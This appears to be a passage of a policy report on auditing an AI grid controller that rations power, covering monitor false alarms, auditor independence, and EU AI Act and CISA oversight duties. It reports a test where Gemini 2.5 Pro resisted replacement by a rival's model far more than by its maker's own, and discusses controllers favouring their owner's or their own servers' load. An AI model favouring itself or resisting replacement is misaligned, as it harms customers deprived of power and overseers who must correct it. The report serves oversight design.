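False alarms can make a good monitor useless. If it checks the controller's own load every five minutes, it makes about 105,000 checks a year. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 105 false alarms. With one real violation a year, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. CISA's guidance warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and advises them to compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real problems occur. The town's monitor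 could check the cap only when a critical load is short of power, and wait for two meters to agree before raising an alarm. Neither precaution would delay the response to a real violation by more than one reading.

### Who should do the audit

The vendor should not be the only auditor, because it has a commercial interest in finding no faults. A utility that chose the controller may not want to find any either. Electricity regulators in the United States dealt with a similar conflict in the 1990s, when many utilities owned both power stations and the transmission lines that their competitors needed. Such a utility could favour its own power stations by telling a competitor that a line was full.

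The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order No. 888 (1996) required utilities that both owned transmission lines and sold power to offer their lines to others under published terms, and to apply the same terms to their own wholesale trade. They could still own both businesses but had to separate the staff who ran the lines from those who sold power. The commission later concluded that this had not removed the opportunities for discrimination or the suspicion of it. Order No. 2000 (December 1999) therefore encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to regional organisations, though joining remained voluntary. These organisations and their staff must not have a financial interest in the companies that trade on the network. Where such companies keep a stake or a role in decisions, the order requires an audit of the organisation's independence by auditors not affiliated with it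 or its transmission owners.

The orders concern who may use transmission lines, not which customers lose power in an emergency, but some of their rules would still suit a company that supplies a controller and also owns data centres on the same network. Under equal terms, the company's data centres would get the same treatment as a competitor's of the same size and priority, which auditors can check by swapping the two in a simulated shortage. Separating staff would prevent the people who run the data centres from editing the list of loads or the objective. Judging by experience with Order No. 888, this separation may not be enough, so an outside organisation should hold the ranking and the logs.

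Amazon Web Services, for example, runs data centres and also supplies the agents that Duke Energy uses for its connection studies. There is no sign that the tools favour Amazon, but an auditor should test for such bias before anyone gives such a tool control of the switches.

A controller might favour its owner without being told to. In the test with real model names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Google's own Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether this difference came from deliberate tuning or from what the model had learned about product families. Auditors should therefore swap owners' names as well as the label "own load".

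Ownership rules cannot solve the whole problem, because a grid operator with no shares in any data centre could still install a controller whose badly written objective makes it favour the servers it runs on. The operator's auditors need both financial independence and the technical access to rerun the controller's decisions. They should take their test copy from the running machine, not from the vendor, and check that it exactly matches the software on that machine.

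### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these controllers to keep logs. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically over their whole lifetime. The records must help people identify dangerous situations and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, and it doesn't specifically require a grid controller to record its own power draw or the alternatives it rejected.

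Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is running, including by overriding its output and stopping it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it runs, and keep the logs under the organisation's control for at least six months. Six months is short for auditing, since logs from a shortage one winter could be deleted before the next.

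These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products covered by separate EU safety laws, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring systems already in use into line by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years.

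It is also uncertain which controllers count as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not yet final. McCann FitzGerald reads the draft to mean that an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it is a safety component and is used by an organisation that the state has designated as critical. A safety component must directly protect the physical infrastructure, so systems that only optimise cost or performance don't qualify. Another firm's summary, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, describes a wider test, under which a system can also qualify if its failure would endanger health, safety or property.

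The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but none matches the town's controller. A system that detects anomalies on a power grid to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk, while one that forecasts demand is not if other systems handle safety. The page also excludes a system that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, which is hard to reconcile with the first example. A controller that sheds load to prevent a blackout would probably be high-risk, since it protects the grid directly. A vendor might argue that a controller that only divides scarce power is an optimiser and therefore not high-risk, although its mistakes could leave a hospital without electricity. A utility can avoid the dispute by writing the logging and oversight duties into its contract with the vendor.

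CISA's guidance is already available but not legally binding. It recommends regular audits, an inventory of AI components and limits on AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. It also notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that tools for explaining AI decisions may not be adequate for industrial plants. When AI controls equipment directly, the guidance warns, problems can escalate before operators notice them, so operators should set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. For the town's cap on the controller's own load, one such threshold could be two consecutive independent readings above the cap.
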